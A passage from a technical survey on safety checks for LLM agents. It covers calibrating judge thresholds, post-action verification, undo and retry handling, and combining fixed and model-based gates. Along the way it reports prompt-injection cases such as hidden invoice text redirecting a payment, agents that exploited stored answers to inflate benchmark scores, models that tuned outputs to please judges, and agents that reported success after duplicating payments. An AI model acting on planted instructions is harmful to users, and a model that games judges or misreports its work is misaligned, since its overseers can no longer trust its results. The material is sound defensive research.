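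The argument requires new violations to resemble those in the calibration set. More exactly, the old and new violations must be exchangeable, meaning that if they were pooled, every ordering of them would be equally likely. A new version of the agent, a revised policy or a different group of customers can break this assumption. Calibration on ordinary cases also does not carry over to text written to mislead the judge.

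The target miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, and the operator has only one. With 19 violations and a target of 5%, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The miss rate averages 5% across such sets, but about one set in seven gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 10%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with a stronger guarantee, that the chosen threshold itself meets the target with high probability, which typically takes more data. To be 95% confident that a fixed threshold misses less than 5% of violations, an operator would need to see it catch 59 in a row.

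Long tasks also require more calibration data. To keep the risk over ten steps below 5%, an operator can divide the target by ten, to 0.5% per step, but must then block everything until the calibration set contains at least 199 violations. Ray's alternative is to calibrate on whole episodes, which avoids dividing the target but requires past episodes that resemble future ones.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extended the method from misses to other kinds of error, with the further condition that the error must move in only one direction as the threshold tightens. Misses meet this condition because a stricter threshold never lets an extra violation through. The share of blocks that are wrong can rise or fall as the threshold tightens, and errors of that type can far exceed the method's target.

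#### What the guarantee covers

How strict a 1% limit is depends on what it is a percentage of. *CORA* (2026), which calibrates a safeguard for agents that operate phones, limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. For the 1,000 proposals with 20 violations, a 1% limit allows 10 harmful actions, half of the violations, and a 2% limit would be met with no gate at all. Ray's method uses only violations for calibration, so its target does not become easier to meet when violations are rare.

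Averages can hide failures within a single call too. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an invoice in which hidden text changes the account that will receive the payment. The agent may legitimately take the amount from the invoice, but untrusted text should never determine the account. Fields that specify where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields in the paper's data. A guarantee that limits violations to 1% of all fields could therefore allow a violation rate of about 8% in these fields, if every violation fell there.

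Rahman and colleagues therefore give each type of field its own threshold, which means each type needs its own calibration data. The lowest target rate that $n$ examples can support is $1/(n+1)$. Destination fields had enough examples for a 1% target, but no calibration set had more than 22 examples of login credentials, so the researchers had to pool these with other high-risk fields.

All of this requires a score, but PolicyGuard returns only "pass" or "block", and Jawad and colleagues point out that many hosted models do not reveal the probabilities behind their answers. Without a score, the operator can still change the prompt. Jawad and colleagues' simpler method generates a pool of candidate prompts and tests each on known attacks that were not used to write the prompts. It discards any prompt whose miss rate might plausibly exceed the target, then keeps the remaining prompt that lets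 through the most harmless text.

Testing more prompts makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the standard has to rise with the number of candidates. A single prompt could qualify for a 5% target miss rate by catching 59 attacks out of 59. If twenty prompts were tested, each would need to catch 117 out of 117, or pass a larger test with a few misses. The selected prompts stayed within the target miss rate on held-out tests from four datasets. These datasets covered planted instructions and leaks of confidential text, but not violations of a company's policy.

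### Twenty-three judges, 132 instructions

Ray compared 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and dedicated guardrail models, on the same 132 items from AgentDojo. The items comprised 97 tasks that a user might set, which counted as compliant, and 35 goals that an attacker might plant, which counted as violations.

The comparison measures each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant item. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1. The 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models were not consistently better, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, Ray found no judge that was reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google that scored 0.813. The test had only 132 items, too few to detect modest differences, so the judges may not be equally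 good.

Ray then repeatedly split the items in half, set each judge's threshold on one half and tested it on the other. With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything. Half of 35 violations is at most 18, and $19 \times 0.05$ is less than one, so $k$ is zero however good the judge is.

At a target of 10%, $k$ is one, and the threshold becomes the lowest score of any violation in the half. Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations at that threshold but blocked 78% of the compliant items. A single violation that looks harmless is enough to lower the threshold to the scores that most ordinary requests receive. Relaxing the target to 20% raised the miss rate to 14%, with an upper bound of 26%, so the data can't confirm that the judge met even that target.

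These items were short instructions, not full tool calls, and the judges saw no conversation or tool results. An item counted as a violation because of where it came from. The same words asking to book a hotel can be harmless from the user and an attack in a tool's output. Some of the errors are therefore weak evidence of how a judge would perform with the proper context. A model with 7 billion parameters did much better on Ray's 60 written-out agent actions, which made the violations easier to recognise. At a 10% target it missed 6% of violations and blocked 3% of compliant actions. At 5% it still blocked everything, again because there were too few violations to calibrate on.

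Context helps only if the model can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical calls and instructions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gave equal scores in all 123.

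## Checks after the semantic stage: before the commit and after the action

The final check can still stop the payments assistant's email after the judge has approved it. The post-condition check runs after the email has been sent, so it can only accept the result, reject it, try to undo it, or report it.

### What a final check can add

Rerunning the pre-condition checks is useful only for facts that may have changed, such as the revocation bit. A final check can also examine things that did not exist earlier, such as the finished text of a report or the combined effect of several actions that the layer has held back.

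*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each step seems acceptable. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the on-call team. Reading logs and notifying the team are part of its job, but the message draws on a secret. Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy, holds its outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which earlier results each change or message depends on. It checks the whole task before either committing the changes and sending the messages, or discarding both.

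Chen and colleagues tested the defences on 45 workflows that all led to a violation when nothing intervened. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The test doesn't measure how common such violations are, since every workflow contained one.

Small error rates also add up within a document. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports that official disclosures contradicted at most 2% of each of four agents' claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. A bank therefore needs to check every claim in a memo before releasing it.

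### FinVerify: checking financial claims

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a checker for numerical claims made by financial agents. They intend it to help human reviewers, so it flags claims but doesn't block anything. A firm could turn it into a final check by holding back a report until every claim has passed.

To decide what to test, the researchers had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. In 145 cases the evidence was missing, was wrong or did not support the claim. Another 32 answers used the wrong formula, definition or interpretation. Only two came from errors in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities, so rerunning the agents' calculations would have caught very few mistakes.

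FinVerify has five sets of tests, called protocols, and fixed rules determine which ones a claim must pass.

| Protocol | What it tests | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | The numbers appear in the evidence and match the company's filings where available | Every numerical claim |
| Temporal integrity | The sources were public by the cutoff date | The question sets a cutoff date |
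| Comparability | Periods, units and entities match, and the answer uses the requested unit | Inputs share a dimension that must match, the question names a unit, or the answer seems to confuse a percentage with a ratio |
| Accounting integrity | The calculation is correct and agrees with the company's filed formula | The claim involves a calculation, or the company has filed a formula for the figure |
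| Financial-model fidelity | The claim uses the right definition | The question or a registry of standard metrics defines the figure |

A language model prepares the inputs. It extracts the requested figure, the numbers behind it, their periods and units, and a word-for-word quote for each number. Ordinary code discards any quote that is not in the evidence or does not contain its number. The protocols then run, and FinVerify combines their results:

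- It returns REJECT if any required protocol proves a violation.
- It returns ABSTAIN if none does but at least one cannot complete its test, or if no protocol applies.
- It returns ACCEPT only if every required protocol passes.

FinVerify rejected a claim that Texas Instruments' total current assets for 2025 were $8,946 million. The claim passed the tests of source, date, comparability and arithmetic because four figures in the company's filing add up to that amount. But the formula the company filed also includes inventory of $4,804 million, which brings the correct total to $13,750 million.

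If a learned component, such as a model that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence, reports a failure, FinVerify treats the result as ABSTAIN. A low score doesn't prove a violation, because the claim may be false or the model may have misread the passage. A REJECT requires a fixed test to find a conflict, for example with a filed number, a publication date or an established formula.

The language model can still affect the result under this rule. If it assigns a number to the wrong year during extraction, a fixed test may wrongly confirm a violation. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

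The comparison between FinVerify and an LLM judge used fixed sets of answers, with Claude Haiku 4.5 for every model step in both. The table's counts of wrong answers include a few answers that contained no usable number.

| Test set | Answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted: FinVerify / judge | Correct answers rejected: FinVerify / judge | Abstentions: FinVerify / judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
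| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 | 190 | 21 / 120 | 65 / 12 | 67 / 1 |
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 99 | 1 / 4 | 17 / 247 | 4 / 3 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 | 22 | 4 / 10 | 6 / 22 | 17 / 0 |
| FinQA | 600 | 117 | 49 / 26 | 46 / 333 | 83 / 24 |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 59 | 43 / 15 | 13 / 338 | 39 / 5 |

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where it could check nearly every answer against numbers and formulas that companies had filed with the SEC. The judge could not see those filings, so comparing the two doesn't show how a judge with the same evidence would have done.

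On FinQA and TAT-QA, where the only evidence was a passage and a table, FinVerify accepted more wrong answers than the judge did, but the judge rejected most of the correct ones. Excluding abstentions, accepting every numerical answer would have been slightly more accurate than FinVerify on both sets, at 83.9% against 81.6% on FinQA and 90.9% against 90.0% on TAT-QA.

Agent Finance Reasoning is the closest of the five to an agent's real work, with long answers that took several steps. Of the answers FinVerify accepted, 76.7% were correct, compared with 56.4% for the judge. But FinVerify accepted only 90 of the 357 answers, which would leave 267 for a reviewer. It also rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers. Even these results may overstate how well FinVerify works, because the researchers derived the five protocols from the wrong answers in this same set.

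### ToolGate: which results to trust

After a tool has run, the layer has to decide whether to believe its reply. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool a contract in Hoare's notation:

$$\{P\}\ \text{tool}\ \{Q\}.$$

ToolGate keeps a trusted state, a structured list of facts the agent has established so far. The agent may use the tool only if this state meets the precondition $P$, and the tool's reply must then meet the postcondition $Q$. For a transfer, $P$ might require a verified account number, and $Q$ might require a receipt with the right recipient, the right amount and a confirmation number.

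ToolGate can't prove in advance that an outside service will satisfy $Q$, so it tests each reply $r$ when it arrives. If $S$ is the trusted state before the call, the state afterwards is

$$
S' =
\begin{cases}
\text{Update}(S, r) & \text{if } r \text{ is well formed and satisfies } Q,\\
S & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

A reply that fails the test therefore leaves no trace in the trusted state, and later steps can't build on it.

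Refusing to record a result does not reverse what the tool did. Suppose the bank sends 4,000 dollars to a supplier but returns an empty receipt. $Q$ fails, ToolGate discards the reply, and the trusted state still contains no record of the payment. If $P$ held before the transfer, it still holds, so the agent may pay again. A daily cap that takes its total from the trusted state would also miss the first 4,000 dollars. Discarding a bad reply is usually enough when a tool only looks things up, but when a tool changes something, the layer also needs to record that the outcome is unknown.

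Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate mainly on whether agents finished their tasks. On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real-world tools, GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 57.0% with both checks. The rate fell to 52.5% without the preconditions and 46.2% without the postconditions. The postconditions rejected 11.8% of all tool calls, more than half of them for empty replies. These results are good evidence that checking replies helps an agent finish its tasks, but they show little about whether it prevents harm. The researchers also acknowledge that their largely static tests may miss problems such as network delays.

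### Soteria: rules over a whole run

A contract covers one call, but many policies depend on several. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine tool contracts with rules about the trace, which is the record of every call with its arguments and result. An airline might require the agent to confirm that a customer hasn't flown any part of a trip before cancelling it. For every cancellation $c$, there must be an earlier check $c'$ such that

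$$c' \prec c, \qquad \text{booking}(c') = \text{booking}(c), \qquad \text{result}(c') = \text{true},$$

where $\prec$ means "happened before". A check on a different booking doesn't count, nor does one that found a flown segment. Another rule requires a refund amount to come from a lookup of the booking, so the agent can't make up the number.

Soteria applies these rules at three points:

1. Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes a plan, and a program verifier tries to prove that every path through it obeys the contracts and rules. The model gets up to eight retries.
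2. Before each call, a monitor adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks it if the result would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan for another way forward.
3. After each call, the monitor tests the tool's postcondition, and Soteria aborts the run if it fails.

Aborting is justified because the proof in the first step assumed that the tools would behave as their contracts say. If the cancellation tool returns a booking that is still active, that assumption was false, and the proof no longer supports the rest of the plan. The abort prevents further steps, but someone still has to find out what happened to the booking.

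He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models, against an unguarded agent and three other guardrail systems. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks, while the best alternatives reached 56.0% and 46.5%. Soteria still leads with that model if violations are ignored, since no alternative completed more than 70.0% of the airline tasks or 53.5% of the retail tasks.

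The third benchmark, Toolathlon, involves long tasks with files and documents. Soteria's success rate with Opus was 18.6%, compared with 11.6% for the best alternative. But the unguarded agent completed 30.2% of the tasks if violations are ignored, so following the rules seems to have reduced task completion there.

Soteria recorded no violations on any task, but as with Hong and colleagues' gates, this follows largely from the design. People checked the model-written rules before use, and the researchers corrected some and added others while auditing the results. A test of the separate parts is more informative. On airline tasks with verified plans but no monitor, 12 violations remained with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus to about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents for the unguarded agent.

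Some of Soteria's rules require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. Soteria can check that a plan includes this step and detect at the end if the agent skipped it, but it can't make the agent do it. Similarly, no gate can guarantee that a payment is later confirmed.

### What can be undone

When a post-condition check fails, the next step depends on whether the action can be reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) borrows three categories of action from database research. An action is reversible if another action restores the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action can produce an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost would be prohibitive.

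Suppose a medical agent saves a draft note with the wrong dose in a patient's record. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly: the system must have saved that state in full, the agent must have authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outside party may have seen or acted on the change. If all three hold, a post-condition check is almost as useful as a final check before the commit, because the layer can catch the error and restore the note. If a nurse has already given the wrong dose, the third requirement fails, and restoring the note doesn't help the patient.

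Restoring a draft can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. A layer should therefore check for later edits before it restores anything.

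A refund is a typical compensation. If an agent charges a customer twice, a post-condition check can find the second charge and trigger a refund. A faster refund is likely to reduce the harm, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counts this as a duplicate despite the refund, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The operator should know the cost of compensation before letting the agent act. Waghmare and Sufi class an action as compensable only if that cost is bounded and knowable.

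An agent can't undo a disclosure. If it emails a patient's file to the wrong address, a backup of the record doesn't help, and deleting the sent message doesn't erase what the recipient has already read. A post-condition check can still stop the next email, alert the hospital's privacy official and preserve the evidence, but only a check before the commit can protect this patient's privacy.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) times each action according to whether it can be undone. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, but it holds the email until the whole trip is settled. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. In a test of 1,000 emails, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and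 none of the 500 invalid ones. That result depends on someone having correctly labelled email as irreversible.

Tools are hard to label correctly. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with AI assistance, using five levels from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as disclosure, and some came from mistakes. The correct level can also depend on the circumstances. Closing a browser tab may be harmless if the page saves drafts automatically, but it can destroy a draft if the page doesn't.

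Few systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The checks before the commit should probably get most of the attention, at least for tools that disclose information or move money.

### When a retry repeats the harm

Repairing a draft is much safer than retrying an action, because extra failed drafts have no added effect on the outside world, while retrying a transfer may repeat the payment. In Leoveanu-Condrei's system, a model's output that fails its contract goes back to the model with the error message, up to a set number of times. The messages accumulate so that the model can avoid repeating earlier mistakes, though each attempt takes time and uses tokens.

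The difficulty is that a timeout doesn't always mean that the action failed, as with a transfer that the bank never acknowledges. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, therefore use a post-condition check to decide whether to retry. After an ambiguous reply, the software waits briefly and reads the outside system's records:

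- If the intended effect is there, it reports success and does not retry.
- If the effect is clearly absent, it sends the call again.
- If it can't tell, it waits and looks again, up to a limit.

The check has to cover the whole intended result. If an agent was supposed to record an invoice with an amount, a check that only confirms that the row exists might approve an entry with no amount.

In simulations with many faults, this method cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on a task that included sending a customer one welcome message. Mansoor and colleagues had instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking, so the gap is larger than it would be against a careful agent. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for one that checked and then retried. With so few runs (25 per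 method in the main experiment), that difference could easily be due to chance.

Li explains that checking first sometimes fails because a request can still be on its way when the agent looks for its effect. The agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and both go through. In tests with simulated services, six leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases when only the reply had been lost, 56% when the original request arrived late, and 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In the double-delivery cases, the agents saw no error that might have prompted them to check.

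Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests without a known limit on the delay. Suppose a request times out, and the agent's method always completes the task within a time $T$ if the original request never runs. Let $\lambda$ be the time a new effect takes to appear in the records. If the original request does run, but only after a delay $\delta$, then

$$\delta > T + \lambda \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the action happens twice}.$$

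Until a late request takes effect, the agent cannot tell it from a lost one. The agent must resend lost requests to complete the task, so it resends late ones too. For example, if a transfer times out at noon and the agent always resends within five minutes, a bank that processes the original at 12:10 will pay the supplier twice.

An agent could wait longer before checking, which worked well when every late request took 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an agent that assumed a one-hour limit on delays still left duplicates in 16% of cases, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes.

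A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent's software attaches to every attempt at the same action. The service carries out each key's action at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, the duplicate rate for late requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models, with no other change. The remaining duplicates arose when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. The layer should therefore create the key and reuse it for retries instead of leaving this to the agent, because fixed code will do both every time.

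When a payment service doesn't accept keys, LEANGUARD's reservation is a reasonable substitute. It blocks a repeat while the outcome is unknown, but the payment may then not be made until a person looks into it. Li's results support asking a person. Agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check the records (13%) than when they had one (about 30%), because without records they usually asked a human operator. However, the operator was simulated and always knew the truth, and a real operator may not.

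In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A post-condition check for payments should therefore read the bank's records and count the payments. A test that only looks for "a payment of 4,000 dollars" would also pass if there were two. The check should run again later, in case a delayed request has gone through since the first check.

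## Combining the stages into one decision

The layer must combine its gates' verdicts into one decision about each call, even when they conflict or a gate never returns a verdict.

### Cheap checks first

Fixed checks usually run first because they cost almost nothing, and every call they settle saves the price of a judge. If a fixed check costs $c_F$, a judge costs $c_J$, and the fixed checks settle a share $r$ of the calls, the average cost per call is

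$$c_F + (1 - r)\,c_J.$$

If the judge takes two seconds and fixed checks settle 60% of calls before they reach it, the average delay is about 0.8 seconds. As with fixed gates alone, the order of the gates doesn't change the decision, provided no gate can override another's block.

Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe a system for running agents that has six layers, arranged roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

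1. The pipeline sorts the action into one of ten domains, such as financial or communication. The operator has set a level of oversight for each: proceed, proceed and log, wait for approval, or stop.
2. Fixed rules look for forbidden keywords, phrases, patterns and tools.
3. A similarity test compares the action with known bad examples.
4. A database query looks for any approval or evidence that the action requires.
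5. The pipeline adds every rule triggered so far to the agent's instructions. This layer blocks nothing.
6. A language model judges ambiguous cases.

The pipeline takes the stricter of the oversight level and the result of the safety checks, so a later layer can tighten the decision but never relax it. In one example, an agent tries to deploy software. Every safety check passes, but the operator requires approval for changes to live systems, so a supervisor has to decide. During a code freeze, a fixed rule would block the same deployment, and no supervisor could approve it.

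The saving depends on which calls skip the judge. At ElephantBroker's medium setting, the judge runs only on actions the earlier layers have not passed. The email about the tenant in 4B contains no forbidden word and may not resemble any known bad example, so it could be sent without a judge reading it. The payments assistant avoids this by having the judge check every message to an unapproved recipient, however harmless it looks.

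ElephantBroker also stores verdicts, so it can answer a repeated call with the same arguments in under 5 milliseconds. That would be dangerous for the daily cap, because two identical transfers of 6,000 dollars would share a stored "allow" even though the second one breaks the limit. Lupascu and Lupascu ran over 2,200 tests, but these check that the software behaves as designed and don't measure how many harmful actions it stops.

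### When the verdicts disagree

| Fixed checks | Judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Approves, or never asked | Block |
| Pass, and the rule needs no judgment | Never asked | Go on to the final check |
| Pass | Approves | Go on to the final check |
| Pass | Rejects | Block, or ask a person |
| Pass | Could not check | Hold the call, then retry or ask a person |
| Could not check | Any verdict | Hold the call, then repair the check or ask a person |

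A fixed rejection overrides a judge's approval, never the reverse, though the judge can still stop a call that the fixed checks have passed.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that adding a judge in this arrangement can't raise the miss rate, because the actions that pass both gates are a subset of those that pass the fixed gate. For the same reason, the false-block rate can only stay the same or rise. The proof assumes nothing about the judge, so it holds even if an attacker controls the judge's answers. But it guarantees only that the layer will miss no more harmful actions than the fixed gate alone, and the payments assistant has no fixed gate for personal data.

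### The failures behind the precedence rule

Vansh Wahi adopts this rule in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* after several months of running a different kind of system, in which one model rewrote another model's instructions, a judge scored the results, and the software kept the version that scored best. The system was used for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. Applying a rewrite in that system was equivalent to a commit.

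In one of the eleven kinds of failure Wahi describes, the rewriting model replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software that read them filled in 3 out of 5 every time. A constant 3 was closer to human reviewers' scores than the original judge's scores had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software adopted the broken version.

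Judges also made bad decisions when the rest of the system worked. One gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors, and praised its error handling as defensive. Another failed an agent for flagging an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon. Elsewhere, agents found stored answers in their working files and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1%.

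Four rounds of rewriting one judge's scoring guide brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the guide unchanged, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. (A model calibrated on human reviewers had produced most of those reference scores.)

In the final design, fixed checks run first, a judge reviews what passes them, and a test of actual results decides whether a change stays. Over roughly fifty rounds, the fixed gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the first checks and the judge's review but then made results worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reviewing a proposed change could not replace measuring its effect, and the same reasoning supports using a post-condition check.

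Fixed code cannot remedy three failures, including the judge's tendency to rank trivial defects above serious ones and its rejection of correct reasoning because the wording was unfamiliar. Retries are also a problem because the rewriting model gets up to three attempts and remembers the judge's objections. An accepted third draft may be better, or it may only be better at satisfying the judge. An agent that receives the judge's reasons each time it is blocked could likewise adjust its actions to satisfy the judge without improving them.

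All of this evidence comes from one family of models, and most of it comes from test sets of fewer than 20 cases. It can't show how often a judge makes mistakes on tool calls, but it is good reason not to let a judge's approval outweigh an arithmetic check.

### The third verdict: "could not check"

A gate that returns only "pass" or "reject" has no accurate verdict for a test it can't carry out, so Bhardwaj and colleagues add a third, "could not check". This verdict is hard to separate from a rejection because either can apply when the program can't read a file. If an agent submits a malformed file, the gate should reject it, and the agent can fix the file and try again. If the gate's own reference list is malformed, the agent can't fix the problem, and somebody has to repair the list. Bhardwaj and colleagues choose between the two verdicts by who was responsible for the file, which the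 operator declares before the run. For the payments assistant, a transfer with no amount is a rejection, while an unreadable daily total is "could not check".

Neither may count as a pass, but programmers allow this by accident because a statement about every member of an empty list is true. Suppose a check requires that every recipient $r$ in the list $R$ be approved:

$$\forall r \in R:\ \text{approved}(r).$$

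If the code that extracts recipients fails and returns an empty list, the condition holds and the email goes out. The repair is to require that there be something to check:

$$R \neq \varnothing \ \wedge\ \forall r \in R:\ \text{approved}(r).$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own catalogue that could pass when evidence was missing, even though the code had already passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to the law reports in its reference list, so an invented case cited to any other series passed unchecked.

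Judges can also fail open. Weng and colleagues describe a gate in STORM, a research agent, that asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests an answer beginning "Yes" or "No". The code blocks the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Across the 40 agents in the study, fail-open handling accounted for 57 of the 130 cases in which the code directly contradicted a required constraint.

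LEANGUARD blocks a call when a value is missing. It also blocks tools whose effects it can't model, such as general shell commands. Sankar and colleagues report that these made up 13% of the calls it stopped on DTap.

A judge may also return an uncertain verdict. In *SafeHarness* (2026), the judge labels a call "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and a second prompt checks whether the user or a planted instruction caused an uncertain call. A layer should record uncertainty separately from a timeout, because only uncertainty is evidence about the action, though FinVerify's ABSTAIN covers both.

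### Fail-open or fail-closed

If a gate breaks down, the operator has to choose between two kinds of harm. Let $p$ be the probability that the unchecked call violates the policy, $H$ the harm if a violating call runs, and $D$ the harm if the layer blocks a compliant one. Failing open is better only when

$$p\,H < (1-p)\,D.$$

For a 4,000-dollar transfer with $p = 0.02$ and a 10-dollar late fee, the expected loss is 80 dollars if the layer allows the call and 9.80 dollars if it blocks it, so the layer should fail closed. The case for failing closed is stronger if an attacker can make the judge time out, because $p$ is then much higher than usual when the judge is down.

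Suppose a doctor asks an agent to place an urgent antibiotic order for a patient with sepsis, and the judge that compares orders with the doctor's notes is unavailable. An hour's delay could kill the patient, so $D$ is very large. But $H$ may be just as large, since the agent might have chosen the wrong patient or a drug the patient is allergic to. Nobody can estimate the values in this formula with much confidence.

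Fixed checks on identity, allergies and maximum dose can still run without the judge. Instead of running the order unchecked or dropping it, the layer can immediately send it to a pharmacist, marked as unchecked. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) takes a similar approach to robots that a language model controls. Ordinary actions fail closed, but the operator can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or requesting human help, under a separate policy with narrow conditions. The signal that an order is urgent should come from a source the agent can't write to, because a planted signal could otherwise switch off the judge.

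A system that fails closed needs a manual alternative. In *Governed MCP* (2026), every tool call goes through one judge, and if it goes down, the gateway denies every call on the system until the judge recovers. A bank could probably tolerate a short outage, but a hospital ward would need another way to place orders.

### Adding a second judge

Suppose two judges each miss 5% of violations and block 10% of compliant actions, and either may block a call. A violation gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent,

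$$\text{miss rate} = 0.05^2 = 0.25\%, \qquad \text{false-block rate} = 1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%.$$

For the earlier 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are violations, the expected number of misses falls from 1 to 0.05, while the number of wrong blocks rises from 98 to about 186. If the two judges always err on the same actions, the miss rate stays at 5% and the wrong-block rate at 10%, and the operator pays for a second judge without any benefit.

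Real judges fall between these extremes. If $b$ is each judge's miss rate and $\varphi$ the correlation between their misses, then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = b^2 + \varphi\, b(1-b).$$

The same reasoning gives the false-block rate. The two middle rows below use correlations from *SynthAVE* (2026), which measured the errors of 21 judge configurations on product data.

| Correlation between errors | Misses | False blocks |
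|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 19% |
| 0.34 (judges from different model families) | 1.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.53 (judges from the same family) | 2.8% | 14.2% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 5% | 10% |

These rows are illustrative, because judges of policy violations may be more or less similar to each other than judges of product data are. Even so, the second judge removes far fewer misses than it would if the two judges' errors were independent, and a second judge from a different model family removes more than one from the same family.

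Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. They answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence predicts fewer than one. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\varphi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

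$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

By this formula, no number of such judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes.

Correlated failure is older than language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Mixing different kinds of defence doesn't reliably prevent this either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven defences against attempts to make one model break its rules, including text filters, a classifier and probes of the model's internal state. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs the researchers could measure. *SAGE* (2026) calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default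 fact". An operator should therefore measure how often the two judges err together instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

### What the checks cost

Yu and colleagues used the airline benchmark to compare their fixed gate with their own version of PolicyGuard, which uses a model to judge every state-changing call. The fixed gate took an average of 3 microseconds per decision and made no model calls, while the judge made 347 over 250 conversations. The average simulated conversation took 74% longer with the judge (37.1 seconds) than with the fixed gate (21.3 seconds). Task success did not differ significantly, but agents were significantly less consistent with a smaller, locally run model as the judge than with the fixed gate.

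The gap narrows once a fixed layer does more than evaluate a rule. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, measured a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds for a control layer over cloud servers. Policy rules took 6.8 milliseconds, and the rest went to fetching the true state, comparing it with the agent's stated reason and writing the record. The total is still far shorter than the delay from most judges. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a judge that reviewed every tool call and explained its verdict added 1.57 seconds to steps that took the agent 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds but gave no reason a person could use.

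A guardrail's label is a poor guide to how much time it adds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) classes both AgentSpec and RoboSafe as rule-based, but AgentSpec added practically no time to a simulated robot's task, while RoboSafe, which has a model reason about every action, added 22.81 seconds.

Operators can also spend less on the judge without removing it. *FinHarness* (2026), a guardrail system for financial agents, sends each step to only one of two judges, the cheap one by default and the more capable one when the risk scores of recent steps warrant it. The cheap judge still has to be good enough to catch an attack that begins with an ordinary-looking payment.

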